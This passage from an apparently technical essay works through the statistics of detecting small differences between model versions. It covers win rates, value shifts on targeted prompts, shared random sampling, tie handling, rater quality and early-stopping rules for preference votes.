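An update can also change a model's values, meaning what it prioritizes when considerations conflict. For example, the old version might encourage a user to tell a friend an unpleasant truth, while the new one recommends a kind lie. Such a change may appear only on the few prompts that raise the conflict.

Suppose two versions of a model give opposite advice on 1% of prompts, and votes split evenly on the rest. If 70% of readers prefer the old version's advice, the new version's overall win rate is 49.8%. Detecting that difference from 50% takes about 490,000 decisive votes, whereas 49 are enough if the vote is limited to the prompts where the advice differs. If readers are evenly divided about the advice, even a vote limited to those prompts will come out at 50%, although the versions disagree on every one.

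An equivalence test on ordinary prompts would not catch this change either. If every reader rejected the new advice, the win rate would still fall by only half a point, well within a two-point limit. A change could pass under that limit even if all readers disliked it on up to 4% of prompts, or if it divided readers evenly on any share of prompts.

The developer therefore has to measure the versions' values directly, on prompts chosen to reveal them. Readers, or software they have checked, can record what each answer recommends without judging which recommendation is better. The developer should collect several answers to each prompt from each version, because the same version may recommend honesty in one answer and a kind lie in the next. If the old version recommends honesty in 80% of its answers and the new one in 60%, about 80 answers from each give an 80% chance of detecting the change.

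A vote on the same answers shows whether readers like the new advice, but as with the GPT-4o update, their approval doesn't settle whether the developer should keep it.

Targeted prompts can also support a limited claim that nothing changed. If a developer draws 300 prompts at random from a large collection of moral dilemmas and finds that the two versions' usual advice is the same for every prompt, it probably differs on fewer than 1% of the dilemmas in that collection. The result does not cover kinds of dilemmas missing from the collection, or how the model behaves when it carries out a task instead of giving advice.

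## Whether the limit lies in the raters or in the test

Detecting a 52% win rate with 90% power takes about 6,600 decisive votes. If the whole difference lies in a tenth of the prompts and people vote only on those, it takes only 66, even with the same raters. A better test design can therefore greatly reduce the number of votes needed when an update changes a few answers a lot, but it helps much less when the update changes every answer slightly.

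### Fixed prompts

Arena's visitors type their own prompts, while MT-Bench has 80 fixed questions and several people judge the answers to each. For pairs of models that appear in both, win rates varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts on Arena as on MT-Bench (0.102 against 0.066). Lee concludes that a vote on a fixed question carries more information than a vote on a visitor's own prompt.

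Part of that ratio arises only because Arena collects one vote per prompt, so its figure includes the randomness of individual voters. On MT-Bench, Lee could separate out some of that randomness (0.015). Adding it back to the MT-Bench figure gives roughly 0.081, which reduces the ratio to about 1.3.

The margins are not clearly larger on MT-Bench either. Lee describes them as larger, but the paper's median margin is 0.285 for MT-Bench and 0.321 for Arena. In samples of 100 votes, the median MT-Bench pair was 9.3 standard errors from an even split, compared with 6.1 for the median Arena pair. Judging by the sample counts, though, this second comparison includes about three times as many Arena pairs as the comparison of median margins.

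The closest pairs were harder to separate on MT-Bench than on Arena. Three of the 15 MT-Bench pairs had margins of 0.10 or less. Their median margin was 0.037, which takes about 1,878 votes to detect, compared with about 506 for the close Arena pairs. But MT-Bench has only about 220 human votes per pair, so each margin has a standard error of more than three percentage points, and three such pairs are weak evidence about fixed prompts in general.

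There is also a mathematical limit to what fixed prompts can save. If every vote uses a new random prompt, its variance is p(1 − p), however much the win rate differs between prompts. Spreading the votes evenly over a fixed set removes the part due to those differences, leaving

p(1 − p) − V

where V is the variance of the win rates across prompts. With a 70% win rate on a tenth of the prompts and 50% elsewhere, V is 0.0036, compared with a total of about 0.25, so the saving is 1.4%. The saving reaches 64% if the new version wins 90% of votes on half the prompts and 10% on the other half, but few late updates are likely to do that.

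With this saving, the developer learns only about those prompts. If win rates vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average over 80 prompts will typically differ from the win rate on all users' prompts by about 2.2 points, no matter how many people vote. That error is larger than the two-point lead the developer wants to detect.

### Moving votes to the informative prompts

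Moving votes between types of prompt helps only when most of the difference between the versions is in a few types. Suppose prompts fall into ten equally common types, and the new version wins 70% of votes on one type and 50% on the others. The information in a vote grows with the square of the margin, so a vote on the affected type provides ten times as much information as the average vote when votes are spread evenly over all ten types.

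The developer first has to find the affected type. For the screening stage of the two-stage method, Lee suggests at least 10 × log m votes per type for m types, or about 23 votes per type for ten types. The standard error of a win rate from 23 votes is about ten percentage points, so the affected type would show the largest margin only slightly more than half the time. Keeping the top three types is safer, but two-thirds of the later votes then go to types with no difference.

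Lee replayed stored MT-Bench votes and found a mean power of 8.1% with the two-stage method and 6.7% with votes spread in proportion. Most of the 15 pairs showed no gain, and the largest gain was 17.5 percentage points. Both averages are barely above 5%, the rate at which the test would find a difference between two identical models, so the improvement is of little practical use. There was no improvement on Arena votes.

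### Voting only where the answers differ

Suppose the two versions give different answers on only 10% of prompts, and the new version wins 70% of the votes on those. If readers must choose on every pair, and their votes on identical answers split evenly, the new version wins 52% overall and the test needs 6,600 votes. If readers may call a tie and always do so on identical answers, about 660 votes are enough, of which 594 are ties. Software can find the identical pairs before anyone votes, and if the developer leaves them out, the test needs only the 66 votes on differing answers.

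Having raters compare only the answers that changed also changes the meaning of the win rate. If a developer reports that people prefer the new version 70% of the time, that figure applies only to the changed answers, not to the typical user's experience. If the developer also reports that 10% of answers changed, readers can work out that the win rate across all answers is 52%, with identical answers split evenly between the versions.

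*Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to automatic scores. When two checkpoints give the same answer word for word, its score cancels out of the difference between them, so the method skips scoring it but still counts the pair in the average. This removed 55.8% of the scoring for updates to a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and 90.1% for updates to another, SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, even compared with scoring each distinct answer only once. The results matched full scoring. The judges were language models that graded single answers from 1 to 10, so human votes might show different savings.

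The savings also depended on how the models generated their answers. Even a single version rarely writes the same long answer twice, so testers will find few identical pairs unless they control the randomness in the models' word choice.

### Sharing the random draws

In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), two models use the same random numbers to generate their answers. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The sampler adds a random number to the logarithm of each probability and picks the token with the highest total. If both models assign the same probabilities, they therefore pick the same token. Each model still gives every answer as often as it would with its own random numbers, so only the pairing of the answers changes.

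On a benchmark with right and wrong answers, using the same random numbers to sample from both models reduces the variance of the difference between their scores by twice the covariance that the sharing creates. This covariance is large for near-copies, which tend to be right or wrong together, and close to zero for very different models. On multiple-choice computer science questions, sharing reduced the number of samples needed for the same precision by 40% for two Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. For more similar models the reduction reached 75%. The method takes no extra computing time, but the tester must control both samplers, and the models must use the same set of tokens. A developer comparing its own checkpoints can usually meet both conditions.

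Side-by-side votes can gain even more, but the win rate itself may change. Suppose a prompt has one good answer and one bad one, and the new version gives the good answer 52% of the time and the old version 50%. Corvelo Benz and colleagues derive the results for this kind of case:

| | New version wins | Old version wins | Same answer | Win rate in decisive votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate random numbers | 26% | 24% | 50% | 52% |
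| Shared random numbers | 2% | 0% | 98% | 100% |

In both rows, the new version leads by two percentage points when all pairs are counted. Detecting this lead with 90% power takes about 13,100 pairs if the versions use separate random numbers, but only about 460 if they share them, because six wins without a loss are already significant. The 100% win rate means that the new version did at least as well whenever both versions used the same random numbers. Its answer may not be better than one the old version would have given with different numbers.

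Rankings can change too. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models in which the model that ranks last with separate random numbers ranks first with shared ones. They rank each model by the share of all its comparisons, including ties, that it wins. If ties counted as half wins, the order in their example would be the same with either method. But if answers have three or more levels of quality, even one version's lead over another can depend on how the tester pairs the answers.

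The researchers also tried sharing random numbers between models on open-ended questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. An 8-bit compressed copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model tied with the original 24% more often when the two shared random numbers. Against all the other models in the study, the original and the copy won 38.6% and 38.3% of comparisons with separate random numbers, too close to rank one above the other. With shared numbers, they won 36.7% and 35.6%, and the original alone ranked first. It remains to be tested whether human votes would show the same pattern.

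Long answers reduce the benefit, because once the two texts differ by a single token, each model continues from a different beginning. If there is a 0.5% chance of diverging at each token, only about 22% of 300-token answers will stay identical. Zhang and colleagues instead compare the likelihoods of whole answers. Their method reuses the old version's answer for the new version whenever the new version is at least as likely to give it. If the new version is less likely to give it, the method reuses it with a probability equal to the new version's likelihood divided by the old version's. Otherwise it draws a replacement from the answers that have become more likely. This makes the pairs differ as seldom as possible without changing how often either version gives each answer. For checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run, the method and the reduced scoring together cut the resources needed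 to generate and score answers by 46–51% at about the same precision.

### Direct votes between the versions

Bakshi and colleagues used simulations to study how a developer should allocate votes on a new version when the previous version's score is already known. For each of 66 pairs of related models, they estimated one model's win rate against the other in three ways. The table shows the typical error of each method in percentage points.

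| Decisive votes on the new version | Against unrelated models | The same votes, corrected for relatedness | Against the old version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| 300 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 3,000 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

About 260 direct votes bring the typical error down to three points. Votes against unrelated models have a bias of about 2.5 points no matter how many are collected. The correction removes this bias only because the simulation assumes its exact size is known, which a developer could not assume for a new checkpoint.

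A three-point error is far too large for detecting a 52% win rate. But the 2.5-point bias is an average over pairs that include different sizes of one model, and it is smaller for versions that are nearly even. At the estimated multiplier of 1.37 for versions, a true win rate of 52% would appear as about 51.5%. Two unreleased checkpoints that are compared only with public models would then need about 49,000 decisive votes between them for 90% power, while a direct comparison would need 6,600. Most of that difference arises because an indirect comparison usually needs four times as many votes, and the rest comes from the bias.

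### Who votes, and on what

Better raters would help if the present ones often pick the worse answer by mistake. Anthropic's crowdworkers may have picked the better answer about 75.5% of the time, judging by how often they agreed with the company's researchers. If that estimate is right, raters who picked it 85% of the time would produce a margin 1.37 times as large. The test would then need 47% fewer votes, so the developer could pay almost twice as much per vote without spending more overall. If people disagree because their tastes differ, however, hiring experts would only replace users' tastes with those of the experts.

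Bakshi and colleagues report one small comparison of experts and crowdworkers on related models. It uses MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts rated each of 10,461 pairs of answers. For two sizes of one model, Tulu 2, crowdworkers' choices were 1.81 times as lopsided as the scores predicted, and experts' choices 1.14 times. For two pairs of models that share a base model, the figures were 1.07 for crowdworkers and 1.35 for experts. They call the check weak, and the interval for the size pair ran from 0.83 to 2.37 even with all raters combined. The dataset also has no pair of model versions. Because each figure is relative to the same raters' choices between unrelated models, the comparison can't show whether experts were better at telling every pair apart.

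Longer conversations could reveal differences that appear only occasionally. Suppose the new version does something noticeable in 1% of its turns, and a reader who sees it once prefers that version 70% of the time. Detecting this with votes on single answers would take about 660,000 pairs. In a conversation of 20 turns, the reader has an 18% chance of seeing it, so about 2,000 pairs of conversations, or 40,000 pairs of turns, would be enough. The reduction is smaller if the reader forgets what they saw by the end, or if the two conversations diverge and the reader judges them on something else.

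Forcing a choice can help or hurt, depending on what people mean by a tie. If those who call a tie would otherwise guess, allowing ties at a rate of 44% cuts the total number of votes needed by 44%. But some of them may have a slight preference that a forced choice would reveal. By the usual formula, forcing is more efficient at that tie rate if their margin in favour of the better version is at least 43% of the margin among other voters. This matters most for close pairs, where ties are more common. In Lee's data, the median tie rate was 21.1% for pairs with margins up to 0.10 and 11.4% for all well-sampled pairs. A developer can record both ties and slight preferences by allowing a tie and then asking which way the person leans.

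### Looking at the votes before the end

Testers who check the votes repeatedly and stop as soon as one version is clearly ahead are more likely to mistake chance for a real difference. If a developer compares a version with itself and checks for significance after every 100 votes, up to 1,000, one copy will appear better in about 19% of tests, compared with 5% for a single check. With 20 equally spaced checks, the rate is about 25%. Stopping early also exaggerates the difference, as small tests do.

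A valid stopping rule sets a stricter threshold in advance. Under the common O'Brien–Fleming rule with five equally spaced looks, the developer stops the test early only if the lead reaches 4.56 standard errors at the first look, 3.23 at the second, 2.63 at the third or 2.28 at the fourth. The threshold at the last look is 2.04. This keeps the overall rate of false alarms at 5%. To detect a 52% win rate with 90% power, the test needs at most about 6,700 votes, slightly more than a test with no early looks. If the true rate is 52%, it stops after about 4,900 votes on average.

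Another rule lets the developer look after every vote. A running score starts at 1, and each vote for the new version multiplies it by 1.04, while each vote for the old one multiplies it by 0.96. If the versions are evenly matched, the expected score after the next vote is

0.5 × 1.04 + 0.5 × 0.96 = 1

times the current score, as in a fair bet. A score that starts at 1 and never becomes negative then has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40. The developer keeps a second score with the two versions' roles reversed and stops when either one reaches 40, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% however often anyone looks.

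If the true win rate is 52%, this rule takes about 4,600 votes on average, but about a fifth of tests would still be running after 6,600. If the true rate is 51%, the score does not tend to grow, so the test may never end. The developer therefore still has to set a maximum number of votes.

### A plan for detecting 52%

Suppose the new version would win 52% of votes if every rater had to choose. The table compares two possible causes. In the left column, the versions differ slightly on every prompt, and raters call a tie on 44% of pairs. In the right column, the versions differ on only a tenth of the prompts, and raters prefer the new one on those prompts 70% of the time. Both columns assume that raters who call a tie would guess if they had to choose.

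| Design, with direct votes and 90% power | Slight difference everywhere | Large difference on a tenth of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice on all prompts | about 6,600 | about 6,600 |
| Ties allowed | about 3,700 | about 660 |
| Ties allowed, average with five planned looks | about 2,800 | about 490 |
| Votes only where the answers differ | about 3,700 | about 66 |

(If 52% is instead the win rate in decisive votes after 44% of voters have called a tie, the test takes about 11,700 votes in all.)

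The developer doesn't know in advance which column applies, but can find out without any votes. The developer first draws 1,000 prompts at random from users' requests, has both versions answer them with shared random numbers, and uses software to remove the identical pairs. If about 100 pairs remain, 100 people each vote on one of them. If 70 prefer the new version, its estimated overall win rate is 52%, with a 95% interval from about 51% to 53%. Forced choices on a random sample of all prompts would take about 10,200 votes to reach the same precision. The 52% describes pairs generated with shared random numbers, so a developer who needs the ordinary win rate still has to collect votes on separately generated answers.

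If nearly all 1,000 pairs differ, if only in small details of wording, removing identical answers barely reduces the number of votes needed. Software could also discard pairs that it judges to have the same meaning, but it might discard differences in tone or emphasis that readers care about. In that case, the developer should plan for the 3,700 votes in the left column, collect them from many people, and schedule the five looks at the results before voting starts.
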